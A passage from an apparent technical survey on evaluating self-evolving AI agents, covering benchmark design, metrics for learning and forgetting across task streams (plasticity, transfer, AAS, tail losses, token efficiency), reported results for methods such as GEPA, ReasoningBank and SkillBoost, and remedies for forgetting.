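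The same thing happened to the EvoPathBench baseline. Its average change from K2 to K5 was −0.082, but its average loss, counting rises as zero, was 0.926. Lin, Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the baseline's loss from each method's loss. SkillBoost's score fell in 21.3 per cent of trials, slightly less often than the baseline's, so these falls don't by themselves show frequent forgetting.

The size of the losses matters as well as their frequency. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to its instructions, had fewer drops than the baseline, at 20.8 per cent, but its average loss was larger, at 1.454.

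More attempts at each probe also reduce the chance variation in scores. Chen and colleagues gave agents eight attempts, usually with 50 probes for each kind of task. With one attempt at each of 50 probes, a score near 70 per cent would have a standard deviation of up to 6.5 points from chance alone. Eight attempts reduce this to at most 2.3 points. The difference between two such scores can still have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so a drop of two or three points is weak evidence of forgetting. Before any learning, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 77.3 per cent on one kind of tool-use task at the start of one stream and 79.2 per cent at the start of another.

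### Repeating the test

Repeated attempts at the same checkpoint show only how much the agent's answers vary, because every attempt uses the same learned state. To measure how much its learning varies, the evaluator has to run the whole stream again, since a different answer in session 3 could lead to a different note and affect everything that follows.

Lin, Liu and colleagues tested one SkillBoost checkpoint 50 times on two probes. On the first, which had a familiar format, it beat the baseline in 43 runs, so anyone relying on a single run would have had a 14 per cent chance of concluding that learning had done harm. On the second, which had changed conditions, it did worse than the baseline in 48 runs. Repeating the tests made the average benefit on the first probe and the harm on the second much clearer, but both results come from only one course of learning.

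Changing the order of tasks changed which method did best. Three methods went through the same five learning episodes in three orders. SkillOpt finished 5.6 above the baseline in the original order but 3.9 below it in the reversed order. SkillBoost finished 0.2 below the baseline in the original order but 5.9 above it in the reversed order. A simple memory method did best in the third order, so any of the three could have come first in a benchmark that used only one order.

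This experiment gave each method only ten opportunities to update in each order, so some of the variation may be chance. The results are still a good reason to distrust a ranking from a single stream. The finance team can't replay a hundred real sessions in a new order, but it could save copies of old requests and run the assistant through them several times in different orders in a test environment.

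Repeating runs is expensive, however. Lin, Liu and colleagues' main experiments used about 1.8 billion tokens, at an estimated list price of 36,280 yuan. A team with less money could reduce the number of checkpoints before reducing the number of complete runs, because extra checkpoints can't show whether a single run's result was luck.

### Matching what the agent learns to what the test requires

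*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu et al., 2026) objects that tests using streams mix up several causes of success and failure. If the finance assistant fails on a new report, its notes may be poor, or it may have failed to retrieve good ones. Its earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful for this one, or their order may have affected what it stored.

Their benchmark, EvoAgentBench, replaces the stream with a separate learning phase followed by a test. It draws on web research, algorithm problems, software repair and professional office work. The main difficulty is choosing test tasks that are related to the training tasks but don't repeat them. The researchers solve this by matching tasks according to the abilities they require:

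1. Three base models attempt a large pool of tasks.
2. A language model compares the successful and failed attempts, then describes the reusable procedures that made a difference. Each description includes when to use the procedure and when not to.
3. The researchers merge descriptions of the same procedure. Three language models judge each possible match, and experts review any case where the judges don't all approve the merger.
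4. The researchers divide the tasks so that every test task shares at least one procedure with a training task.

The resulting set has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks. For the finance team, reconciling invoices with bank payments could prepare the assistant to reconcile expense claims with card statements, because both involve matching records and investigating any that don't match. By contrast, two sales reports might share a topic but no useful procedure.

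EvoAgentBench also includes a reference condition called Anchor, which checks whether the training tasks contain something useful. Anchor gives the agent skills that the researchers extracted from the training tasks, and uses the researchers' labels to choose the right skills for each test task. A deployed agent would not have these labels. Anchor beat the baseline in every combination of agent and subject, so a lack of relevant experience alone would not explain a method's failure to improve.

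The objection to streams is sound if the aim is to find out why a method failed. But EvoAgentBench only partly separates the causes. Anchor has different skills from the automatic methods and a better way of choosing them, so its advantage could come from either. An experiment could use Anchor's labels to guide the agent's retrieval of each method's notes. If the scores rose to Anchor's level, that would show that the notes were good and retrieval was the problem.

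A test of lifelong evolution also needs to cover scheduling and retrieval. A refund note doesn't help the finance team if the assistant can't find it among hundreds of others in session 80. EvoAgentBench can't detect forgetting during a stream, because learning ends before the test begins. Its tasks also overstate the gains we should expect in ordinary work, because every test task has relevant training and the selection favoured tasks with room for improvement. EvoAgentBench acknowledges that the size of the gains applies only to this selection.

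*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for simulated household tasks. An agent learns from two basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then attempts a longer task that combines actions of the same kinds. The benchmark compares this agent with one that attempts the longer task without practice. This clearly tests whether skills combine, but again there is no long period in which the agent could lose them.

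The two approaches can be combined. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that build up knowledge before use and then keep updating it. An evaluator could first test such an agent on tasks matched by ability, then run it on a stream of tasks and repeat the original tests. The first test would show whether the agent had learned the procedure, and the later ones would show whether it had retained it.

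### Tasks that depend on earlier work

In most task streams, an agent could complete a late task without having done the earlier ones. In office work, later tasks often depend on earlier ones. For example, a quarterly forecast may use a table that the assistant produced last month. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes streams in which some tasks require facts, decisions or files from earlier ones.

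One part of the benchmark tests knowledge. The agent learns a rule, applies it without a reminder, receives a correction, and later must recall the amended rule. Typically, 19 other tasks come between the first statement of the rule and the test of recall. Some requests include a temporary exception, which the agent should follow once and then drop. Others ask about a rule the agent hasn't been told yet, to check that it says so instead of making one up.

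Another part tests skills such as data analysis and programming. An agent practises each skill on several tasks and then gets an unseen probe, either immediately or after up to ten unrelated tasks, so the evaluator can check whether the skill fades over longer gaps. In one stream, the agent must prepare a table of data before it can build a model to predict house prices. This is realistic, but it makes failures harder to interpret, because a poor forecast may come from a faulty table rather than a failure to learn forecasting.

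EvoLink-Bench runs each agent under three conditions. Reset clears its files and memory before every task. Frozen keeps the files and history but turns off the learning updates that follow each task. Evolving keeps everything and allows updates if the agent can make them. The difference between Reset and Frozen matters to the finance team because a table left in a shared folder can help with the next task even if the assistant has learned nothing about making tables.

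The benchmark also keeps retries separate from learning. An agent can submit an answer up to three times and receives feedback after a failure. The benchmark records whether the first submission passed, and any learning update happens only after the last submission. Without this separation, an agent that always needs two corrections could appear as successful as one that gets the report right the first time.

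Chen, Lu and colleagues included some agents with no learning procedure switched on, which provide a check on the comparison. One of them, OpenCode, scored 6.0 points higher on the skill tasks under Evolving than under Frozen with one base model, and 3.9 points lower with another. Learning updates can't explain either difference, so a similar gain by an agent that does learn would be weak evidence that its updates helped. Chen, Lu and colleagues call their results descriptive because some runs used different software versions, weren't guaranteed equal budgets, and lacked repetitions. They also say that proving useful learning would require matched probes with and without the saved lesson, which a state-off test provides.

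### Giving the baseline the same computation

Part of an evolved agent's gain may come from using more computation. In EvoPathBench, SkillBoost used 121 million tokens, while the baseline used 34 million. In EvoAgentBench, GEPA raised the average score of agents using the model Gemma-4-31B by 5.7 points, but those agents also took over 40 per cent more turns. The standard baselines don't show how well the original agents would have done with the same resources.

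EvoPathBench partly tests whether using more tokens is enough to improve an agent's score. An agent given the raw history of recent episodes used 142 million tokens, more than SkillBoost, but scored slightly below the baseline overall. Reading more text was therefore not enough to produce a gain. But the agent used most of those tokens for reading, and it might have made better use of them by reasoning for longer or comparing several possible trades.

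A stricter control gives the baseline as many tokens as the evolved agent and lets it use the extra ones on the current task. Suppose the evolved finance assistant uses 30,000 tokens per report and the baseline uses 10,000. The evaluator could let the baseline write three reports and choose one without seeing the right answer. If this raises the baseline's score from 65 to 68, the evolved assistant's advantage falls from 5 points to 2.

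The budget should also include the tokens used for learning. If the assistant uses a million tokens to write and check notes that it then uses for 100 reports, learning adds 10,000 tokens per report. Over 1,000 reports, it adds only 1,000 tokens per report. The evaluator should therefore state how long the team expects to use the notes.

Even with equal budgets, the evaluator can't tell whether the content of the notes matters. To test this, the evaluator could replace the finance assistant's notes with notes of the same length from an unrelated team. If the assistant does just as well with the unrelated notes, its improvement didn't come from what it learned about finance.

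## Scoring task performance across a sequence of tasks

Testing frozen checkpoints on held-out probes produces a table of results. Chen and colleagues write each entry as A[t,k], the accuracy, in per cent, of the agent saved after t tasks when it attempts the probes for task family k. A row shows the agent's accuracy on every family at one point in the stream, and a column shows how its accuracy on one family changed. Most scores for improvement over time average the differences between pairs of entries, so the result depends heavily on which entries the evaluator picks.

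### One stream scored in several ways

The workflow stream that Chen and colleagues used is small enough to work through in full. The agent worked with tools such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. It learned from a block of 50 tasks in the family that requires questions about missing details, then from a block of 50 in the family that penalises needless questions. With GEPA, the method that rewrites the agent's prompt, the results were as follows:

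| Checkpoint | Requests with missing details | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning (t = 0) | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| After the first block (t = 50) | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| After the second block (t = 100) | 56.3 | 83.8 |

The paper gives the starting scores and the gains, and the other entries follow by arithmetic, though rounding makes the 78.6 approximate.

The quickest way to score this stream is to compare the last row with the first. Terminal advantage does so for every family and takes the average, with T as the length of the stream:

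terminal advantage = average over all families of (A[T,k] − A[0,k])

The first family ended 2.5 points above its starting score and the second 6.5 points above, so the terminal advantage, which is the average of the two, is 4.5 points. This average does not show that the agent gained 15.5 points on the first family and then lost 13.0 of them. ReasoningBank, which retrieves written lessons, also averaged 4.5 points at the end of the same stream, but it gained 4.5 on each family.

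The agent learned to ask for missing details, then lost much of that behaviour. It asked in fewer than 6 per cent of attempts before learning, in 119 of 400 after the first block, and in only 45 of 400 after the second, because GEPA had rewritten the prompt to tell the agent to use its tools without asking. The fall of 13.0 points is far too large to be chance variation in the agent's answers, but the final gain of 2.5 points could easily be.

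Average advantage uses all the checkpoints after the start instead of only the last:

average advantage = average over all families and later checkpoints of (A[t,k] − A[0,k])

For GEPA, the four differences are 15.5, 1.3, 2.5 and 6.5, which average about 6.4. This average is higher than the terminal advantage because it includes the period when the agent still had the first skill. A finance team that uses its assistant every day may care more about this number, since it reflects the benefit during the hundred sessions as well as after them. It is a rough estimate, though, because there are only two later checkpoints.

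A low score in the middle of a stream can have causes other than forgetting. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-evolving agents, replays every saved version of an agent on the same 80 training tasks. One method finished with a positive net effect, but a version from partway through had a broken execution path. The method could edit the agent's harness, so the failure may have been unrelated to what the agent knew. Average advantage would fall whether the agent had forgotten something or its harness had broken, and an evaluator would have to read the records of the failed tasks to find the cause.

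### Separating what the agent learned from what it lost

Chen and colleagues divide the overall result into three quantities, which they calculate for each family:

plasticity = A[end of k's block, k] − A[0,k]

forgetting = max(0, A[end of k's block, k] − A[T,k])

interference = average of max(0, A[0,k] − A[t,k]) over the checkpoints up to the start of k's block

Plasticity is the gain in performance by the time the agent finishes learning from a family of tasks. Forgetting and interference measure only drops in performance, because the "max" sets every rise to zero.

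GEPA's plasticity was 15.5 points on the first family and 6.5 on the second, averaging 11.0. Its forgetting was 13.0 points on the first family and 0 on the second, averaging 6.5. It had no interference, because its score on complete requests rose slightly while it was learning from incomplete ones. ReasoningBank's score on complete requests fell by 1.5 points over the same period, which counts as interference.

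GEPA's average plasticity minus its average forgetting is 11.0 − 6.5 = 4.5 points, which equals its terminal advantage. The two are equal whenever no family improves after its own block. Another agent could reach the same terminal advantage by gaining 4.5 points on each family and forgetting nothing. Its developers would need to help it learn more, while GEPA's would need to reduce its forgetting.

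The last family in a stream can't show forgetting, because the stream ends as soon as the agent has learned it. Including this automatic zero halves GEPA's average forgetting from 13.0 to 6.5. In a stream of ten families, the same zero would lower the average by only a tenth, so average forgetting is hard to compare between streams of different lengths.

Plasticity can also include learning from other families. Of the 6.5 points on complete requests, the agent gained 1.3 before it had seen any and 5.2 during the block itself.

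A gain is easier to interpret alongside the starting score. GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first family and only 6.5 on the second, but these gains removed similar shares of the initial errors, about 34 per cent and 29 per cent.

### Transfer between tasks

The idea of scoring a learner from such a table is older than language-model agents. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on sequences of 20 tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits rotated by different angles. Most research at the time reported only average accuracy across all the tasks. They proposed testing the classifier on every task after it finished learning each one, and calculating two further scores from the results. In the notation used here, these are:

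backward transfer = average over all families except the last of (A[T,k] − A[end of k's block, k])

forward transfer = average over all families except the first of (A[start of k's block, k] − A[0,k])

Backward transfer is the effect of learning a task on performance on earlier tasks, and forward transfer is the effect on later ones. The starting score A[0,k] matters much more for an agent than for an untrained classifier, because the agent already has the abilities of its base model while the classifier starts by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also suggested testing more often than once per task, which turns each column of the table into a learning curve.

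GEPA's backward transfer on the workflow stream is −13.0, and its forward transfer is +1.3. Backward transfer is twice the size of average forgetting here because it leaves out the last family. It also includes gains, which can offset losses. If the finance assistant gets 10 points better at old invoices and 10 points worse at old sales tables, its backward transfer on those two families is zero, while its forgetting averages 5 points. An evaluator who wants to know whether the team has lost anything needs the forgetting score.

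When two models have similar final accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend the one with more transfer in both directions. This rule doesn't pick a winner when each model leads in one direction. GEPA and ReasoningBank tied on terminal advantage, but ReasoningBank had better backward transfer (−8.0) and worse forward transfer (−1.5) than GEPA. The choice between them depends on whether the team expects more old tasks or more new ones.

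Later papers use the same names for different calculations. Zheng and colleagues define forward transfer as the score just after learning a family minus the score of an agent with no experience. For GEPA this gives 6.5 instead of 1.3, because the later score includes what the agent learned from the family itself. They also measure forgetting from the agent's best score on a family, instead of its score at the end of that family's block. If the finance assistant scores 70 on sales tables after practising them, 76 after some related work on budgets, and 68 at the end, it has forgotten 8 points by their definition and 2 by the end-of-block definition.

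*PATH-Bench* tracks an agent's score on a single probe task, repeated among other tasks. The agent takes the probe once before any learning (the cold score) and again after five tasks chosen to help with it (the warm score). Forward transfer is the average of all later scores minus the cold score. Backward transfer counts only rises above the warm score, so it is never negative, and forgetting counts only falls below the warm score.

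These three numbers are most useful together. On code-writing tasks, in sequences of mostly helpful tasks, a simple retrieval system called BGE-M3 RAG had a forward transfer of 0.70, a backward transfer of 6.21 and forgetting of 11.51. Its later scores were therefore 5.30 points below the warm score on average, and the warm score must have been 6.00 points above the cold one. The system learned something useful in its first five tasks and then lost most of it. A reader who saw only the backward transfer and assumed the 2017 definition would conclude that later experience had helped.

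### Scores collected as the work arrives

All these measures require extra tests at every checkpoint. A cheaper approach is to score each task once, when it arrives, and look for a trend. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, used it for teams of agents with memory. If Sᵢ is the score on the i-th task, the running mean after t tasks is:

AS(t) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₜ) / t

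They then summarise the whole stream by averaging the running means, which gives a score called AAS:

AAS = (AS(1) + AS(2) + … + AS(T)) / T

AAS has a serious flaw as a measure of improvement. An assistant that scores 40, 50, 60 and 70 on four equally difficult tasks has running means of 40, 45, 50 and 55, so its AAS is 47.5. A second assistant that gets the same scores in reverse order has running means of 70, 65, 60 and 55, so its AAS is 62.5. Both have a plain average of 55, but AAS is 15 points higher for the assistant that is getting worse.

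The cause is that early scores count many times over. The first score is part of every running mean, while the last is part of only one. In a stream of T tasks, the weight of task i is:

(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) / T

With 100 tasks, the first has a weight of 5.19 per cent and the last 0.01 per cent, so the first counts about 519 times as much. The first 50 tasks account for 84 per cent of the weight.

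Early tasks deserve some extra weight, because an assistant that learns its job in five sessions is more useful than one that takes fifty, and AAS does reward fast learning. Subtracting the baseline's AAS also removes the effect of easy or difficult tasks, but it leaves the weights unchanged. A score used to support a claim of lasting improvement should reward a long late advantage more than a brief early one, and AAS does the opposite. Over 100 sessions, a 10-point advantage in only the first ten would raise AAS by 3.3 points, while a 10-point advantage in all of the last fifty would raise it by 1.6.

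Results from Wu and colleagues show this effect. With a memory system called LLMA-Mem, a team of agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 research tasks had an AAS 5.92 points above that of the same team without memory. They also report a total gain of 321.8 points over those tasks, which is only 3.2 points per task. Both figures average the same differences between the two teams, but AAS gives early tasks more weight, so its higher value means that the advantage tended to be larger on early tasks than on later ones. We would expect the opposite if memory became more useful as it grew, although the early weights are so heavy that a few lucky early results could explain the pattern.

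Zheng and colleagues describe a similar measure, average incremental performance, that avoids the worst of the problem. It also averages a series of averages, but the agent retakes all its earlier tasks at each step, so its later averages fall if it loses a skill. In AAS, the assistant's score of 70 from session 1 stays in every running mean, even if the assistant could no longer repeat it. However, retesting requires the extra test runs that AAS was meant to avoid.

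The total gain of 321.8 points is an example of a better measure that needs no retesting. Cumulative gain adds up the differences between the agent and a baseline without memory, whose scores are N₁, N₂ and so on:

cumulative gain after t tasks = (S₁ − N₁) + (S₂ − N₂) + … + (Sₜ − Nₜ)

Every task has equal weight, and the baseline accounts for changes in difficulty. A rising curve shows only that the agent is still ahead of the baseline. Wu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that memory keeps improving performance, but the agent's lead may be constant or even shrinking. If the finance assistant is 10 points ahead in each of the first fifty sessions and 2 points ahead in each of the last fifty, its cumulative gain rises throughout and ends at 600. The slope of the curve measures the lead, so the curve steepens as the lead grows and flattens as it shrinks.

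Even a steep curve doesn't show that the agent has kept any particular skill. In *PATH-Bench*, the agent with BGE-M3 RAG averaged 45.5 on tool-use tasks, compared with 42.8 for the agent without memory. But its later scores on the recurring probe averaged 1.5 points below its first. Evaluators would need at least a few repeated probes to notice such a decline.

### Rare but severe losses

Averages can also hide a small number of very bad outcomes. Suppose the finance team runs its assistant through old requests 20 times, in different orders. In 18 runs the assistant forgets nothing, but in the other two it loses 15 and 25 points on sales tables. The mean loss is only 2 points, but the mean of the worst 10 per cent of losses is 20. If the team can deploy only one of the resulting assistants, it has a one in ten chance of getting one that lost 15 or 25 points.

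Lin and colleagues report this measure, known as conditional value at risk, for EvoPathBench. After unrelated learning, the worst tenth of SkillOpt's losses averaged 12.67 and accounted for most of its average loss of 1.45.

The evaluator has to subtract the baseline's figure here too. The worst tenth of the baseline's losses averaged 7.46, so SkillOpt's average was about 5.2 higher. SkillBoost, the method with the largest overall gain, had a worst-tenth average of 5.80. Lin and colleagues describe the leading methods as suffering severe losses on a minority of paths, but SkillBoost's severe losses were smaller than the baseline's, so they are not evidence that its updates made such losses worse.

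Estimating the tail takes a lot of data. With 20 runs, the worst 10 per cent is only two runs, so one more bad run could change the estimate greatly. A team with few runs would do better to list every large loss and look into its cause.

### Gain per token

To compare gains with their cost, Lin and colleagues divide an agent's gain over the baseline by the extra tokens it used, in millions:

token efficiency = gain over baseline / extra tokens in millions

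The token counts include carrying out tasks and writing and checking updates. SkillOpt gained 0.551 for 36.3 million extra tokens, an efficiency of 0.0152 per million tokens. SkillBoost gained 0.802 for 86.8 million, an efficiency of 0.0092. SkillBoost's gain was 45.5 per cent larger but took 2.39 times as many extra tokens. Its additional gain of 0.251 over SkillOpt took about 50 million more tokens, or 0.005 per million, about a third of SkillOpt's rate. Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on the value of a better trade, which the ratio doesn't measure.

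Like cost per gain, this ratio is misleading when learning lowers performance. An agent that stored short reflections on each episode finished 0.132 below the baseline and used 2.4 million extra tokens, for an efficiency of −0.056. The agent given its raw history finished 0.084 below the baseline and used 108 million extra tokens, for an efficiency of −0.0008. The second agent's efficiency looks about seventy times better, mainly because it used far more extra tokens. Reporting the gain and the extra tokens separately avoids this problem.

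Token use can also fall as an agent learns. If an assistant used to need 10,000 tokens for a correct sales report and now needs 6,000, it has improved, even if its accuracy is unchanged. *SEA-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for self-evolving agents, therefore measures token use alongside the success rate and treats using fewer tokens as a sign of efficient learning. Both measures are needed because an assistant can also save tokens by giving up early.

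### Scores to report together

An evaluator can publish the full table of A[t,k] for a short stream, but a long stream needs a summary. The scores below cover the main ways a single average can mislead. Scores for each family should appear before any average across families. Transfer scores are also useful if the report gives their formulas. AAS is best left out because a declining agent can score higher on it than an improving one.

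| Score | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Starting and final accuracy for each family | Overlooking a loss on one kind of task because of a gain on another |
| Average advantage over all checkpoints | Judging the whole stream by an unusually good or bad final checkpoint |
| Plasticity | Praising an agent for forgetting little when it had learned little |
| Forgetting | Assuming that the agent still has a skill because it once learned it |
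| Interference | Missing harm to kinds of work that the agent hasn't reached yet |
| Mean of the worst 10 per cent of losses, compared with the baseline's | Approving a method that is usually safe but occasionally loses a great deal |
| Gain over the baseline and extra tokens, as separate figures | Ignoring the cost of a gain, or rewarding an agent for wasting tokens |

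## What tests show about learning and forgetting

Agents that learn from experience usually finish a stream of tasks somewhat better than they started, but later learning can undo the gains. In the widest comparison, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Canadian institute Mila ran GEPA, ReasoningBank and Meta-Harness on the same four streams. All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash and learned from blocks of 50 tasks, with only success or failure as feedback.

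### Gains on new tasks

In the topic stream, agents queried databases on Formula 1, an online coding community and thrombosis, in that order. The workflow stream is the one in which GEPA taught an agent to ask for missing details and then overwrote that behavior. The domain stream started with simulated science experiments, followed by tool use and then database queries. The compound stream combined two of the databases with both kinds of tool-use request. The table shows terminal advantage in percentage points.

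| Stream | GEPA | ReasoningBank | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | −1.7 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Domain | 6.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Compound | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Each figure in the bottom row has a standard deviation of about one point from chance variation in the agents' answers. GEPA's 3.7 is therefore unlikely to be due to this variation alone, but Meta-Harness's 1.4 could be. The published counts for the workflow stream also imply that each method had only one learning run, so a second run might rank the methods differently.

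The agents did poorly on the topic stream partly because they failed to learn. With GEPA, the agent finished its practice on the thrombosis database 3.5 points below its starting score. Each database has its own layout and conventions, and rules learned from the first two may have interfered.

Gains also shrank when conditions changed in EvoPathBench's simulated market. Lin and colleagues compared nine methods with a non-evolving baseline after five practice episodes. Seven beat the baseline on probes with a familiar format and new prices, but only four did when the presentation of the market or the opponents changed. SkillBoost's lead over the baseline fell from 1.597 on familiar probes to 0.537 on changed ones. SkillOpt went from 0.763 above the baseline to 0.273 below it, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

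A state-off test supports SkillBoost's result. Without its learned instructions, SkillBoost's score on the held-out probes fell by 1.238, while SkillOpt's barely changed. But the same team developed SkillBoost and EvoPathBench, so other researchers need to confirm SkillBoost's lead.

The skill files of all five skill-writing methods grew during the stream, but longer instructions did not reliably help. SkillOpt kept improving with the shortest files, while SkillGrad wrote longer ones, used over 80 per cent more tokens than the baseline, and scored 0.081 lower overall.

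Lin and colleagues also gave three smaller models the instructions that Qwen3.8-Max had learned. SkillBoost's instructions raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B by 1.96, close to the 2.19 it gained from training on the larger model's records. They raised the scores of two even smaller models by only 0.27 and 0.03. If the finance team changed its assistant's base model, the team could keep the notes, but they might help much less.

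Chen, Lu and colleagues tested five ready-made agent frameworks on EvoLink-Bench and found that keeping information helped agents recall facts and rules much more than it helped them do skilled work. With GPT-6.1 Terra, letting the OpenCode framework keep its files and history raised its score on knowledge tasks from 45.3 to 81.7, but its score on skill tasks stayed at about 57. Turning on learning updates in another framework, Prime Agent, raised its score on knowledge tasks from 63.0 to 85.9 and left its score on skill tasks at about 37.

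Some large differences again had nothing to do with learning updates. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the Hermes framework scored 13.85 points higher on skill tasks with updates on than with updates off, although its learned state had no recorded changes. Another framework, Adaptive Auto-Harness, did change its state and scored 13.27 points higher on the 30 final probes. Learning could explain this gain, but Hermes had a similar one with no recorded update.

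### Edits that reach every task

With GEPA, advice on every kind of task competes for space in one shared prompt. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the prompt came from each block of the topic stream. After the first block, the whole prompt concerned the Formula 1 database, and the agent scored 7.5 points above its starting score on that database. As advice on other databases took up space, the Formula 1 share fell to 75 per cent and then 40 per cent. The agent's Formula 1 score fell too, first to 3.5 points above its starting score and then to 2.0 points below it.

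In the compound stream, GEPA condensed its prompt's seven sections on databases from 3,386 characters to a single section of 1,034 when tool-use tasks arrived. By the end of the stream, the agent had lost a 4.0-point gain on the Formula 1 database. The database instructions had also lowered the agent's performance on tool-use tasks before it practised any of them. They told the agent to explore the database, which led it to look things up when it should have asked the user, and its score on requests with missing details fell 6.8 points below the starting level.

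*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) found far larger losses. It used Meta-Harness and a similar method, AHE, in which one agent diagnoses failures and another edits the harness. The base model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the tasks were 50 software repairs, 50 requests to write tests that expose a bug, and 30 requests for new features. Each harness evolved on one kind of task, then for five more rounds on another, and was then retested on the first kind. The study covered all six possible orders.

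Scores rose on a single kind of task, much as Synergy's did over repeated passes. Meta-Harness raised the share of successful repairs from 82 to 94 per cent, but the share fell to 32 per cent after it went on to evolve the harness for new features. Evolving for test-writing reduced success on repairs even more, by 98 per cent for Meta-Harness and to zero for AHE.

The harness was tested on the same tasks it had learned from, so its score of 94 per cent partly reflects practice on those particular repairs. Losing that practice can't explain the whole fall to 32 per cent, because the harness scored 82 per cent before any learning.

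Zhao and colleagues then looked at tasks that had passed before the second stage and failed after it. New checks on the agent's work accounted for 87.1 per cent of these failures. To measure the effect of one check, they took AHE's best repair harness, which succeeded on 96 per cent of tasks, and added a rule from the test-writing stage that rejected any change outside the test files. Success fell to zero because a repair has to change the source code.

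They tested two other additions separately. One was a workflow from the feature-writing stage that blocked commands for downloading software. It reduced success to 66 per cent and more than tripled the time per task. The other, reminders about time and repeated failures, left success at 96 per cent but made the agent 79 per cent slower.

Some of this loss is closer to obstruction by a new rule than to forgetting. In the first experiment, deleting the new rule would restore the old score because nothing else had changed. But when GEPA condenses seven sections into one, the advice it drops is lost unless someone saved an earlier prompt. If the finance assistant stops subtracting refunds, the team should find out whether the instruction is gone or a newer check is blocking it.

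Zhao and colleagues suggest that forgetting is worse when two kinds of task are less related, while Chen and colleagues found their worst forgetting between tasks that look almost identical. These results can be reconciled, because in both experiments forgetting was worst when similar requests called for opposite actions. Repair and test-writing tasks, for example, both start from a report of a software problem, but one requires changing the code and the other requires changing the tests.

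In EvoPathBench, most of SkillOpt's forgetting occurred in a minority of runs. When its score fell, the average drop was 5.63, against 3.11 for the baseline. SkillX's score fell in only 10.6 per cent of trials, but this may be only because it had little to lose. It had gained just 0.252 on familiar probes and nothing on changed ones.

### Memories that match the wrong task

ReasoningBank never rewrites the prompt, so one lesson can't erase another. The requests in the domain stream differed so much from one another that the agent always retrieved a memory of the right kind once it had one, and Chen and colleagues measured no forgetting.

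The workflow stream was much harder because its two kinds of request look alike. After the first block, the agent's score on requests with missing details had risen by 12.5 points, but by the end this gain had shrunk to 4.5 points. By then, 52 per cent of its attempts at those requests retrieved a memory from the other kind of task, which made it more likely to act without asking. The useful memories were still in the store, but the agent was retrieving newer ones that matched the request equally well.

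Before the agent had practised a kind of task, it had only unsuitable memories to retrieve. In the topic stream, memories about the first two databases lowered the score on the thrombosis database by 3.5 points. Retrieving only memories above a minimum similarity might prevent some of this harm, but requests about different databases were barely more alike than requests from entirely different domains.

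ReasoningBank lost less than GEPA overall and learned less. Its average plasticity was 3.3 points, with 1.9 points of forgetting and interference combined, compared with 6.2 and 4.3 for GEPA. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods gain plasticity by giving up stability.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than this comparison suggests. An agent that learns nothing has no gain to forget, so some link between plasticity and forgetting is inevitable. Both calculations also use the score at the end of a block, so a lucky result there raises both. The compound stream did not fit the pattern, since Meta-Harness had the lowest plasticity of the three methods there and the largest losses.

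### Replacing a rule that has changed

Remembering a lesson is useful only while the lesson is still right. In EvoPathBench's reversed-rule streams, Lin and colleagues measured how much each of the nine methods improved after one and two episodes under the new rule, making 18 comparisons. Even if none of the methods worked, there would be about a 60 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸) that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, assuming the comparisons were independent.

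No effect remained significant after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The largest average improvement after two episodes, 0.716, came from a memory method that drew a rule from each individual episode, but that method scored below the baseline on both kinds of ordinary probe. The agents may still be able to revise a rule, since two episodes of new evidence may be too few to show it when market returns are noisy.

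Agents can also replace a rule too readily. In the compound stream, Meta-Harness updated its prompt, memory and skill files with a rule against guessing missing details. The agent then asked for clarification in 60.8 per cent of the relevant attempts. When the next block contained only complete requests, an edit overwrote all three files with instructions to act immediately. After that, the agent asked for clarification in 8.5 per cent of attempts, and its score on requests with missing details fell by 10.2 points.

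The old rule was still correct for incomplete requests and, like the finance assistant's refund rule, needed only a condition attached to it.

### Remedies for forgetting

The most developed remedy comes from Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*. They call it Capability-Preserving Evolution, and it penalises updates that disturb whatever supported earlier skills. The agent looks for a new learned state R that minimises:

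error on the new tasks + λ × Ω(R, R_old)

Ω measures how far the new state departs from the useful parts of the old one, and λ sets how much weight that departure gets. If λ is zero, the agent learns only for the new tasks. A very large λ would almost stop it from learning.

For an agent that changes its weights, the penalty is:

Ω = ½ × [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁,old)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂,old)² + …]

Each θ is a weight, and each F estimates how much earlier skills depend on it. If a weight with F = 10 and another with F = 0.1 both change by 0.2, their penalties are 0.2 and 0.002. The second weight can therefore change far more freely.

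Yu and colleagues also derive the harm from a small update that ignores earlier tasks:

rise in error on old tasks ≈ ½η² gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the step, g is the slope of the error on the new tasks, which sets the direction of the step, and H describes how sensitive the old tasks are to movement in each direction. A fairly large step can leave performance on the old tasks intact if they don't depend on what it changes. The derivation assumes that no small change would have improved the agent on the old tasks, and that the agent's state changes smoothly. Edits to text and code often have abrupt effects, as with the single check that took repairs from 96 per cent to zero.

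Yu and colleagues apply the idea to prompts and workflows through plain instructions. They extract the goals, output rules and precautions from a workflow that already handles simple customer-service tasks, then tell the model that edits the workflow to respect them as it evolves on complex tasks. With GPT-5.1 as the editor, the evolved agent's average score was 52.8 per cent on simple tasks and 33.4 per cent on complex ones. Without the instructions, the averages were 41.8 and 23.9 per cent.

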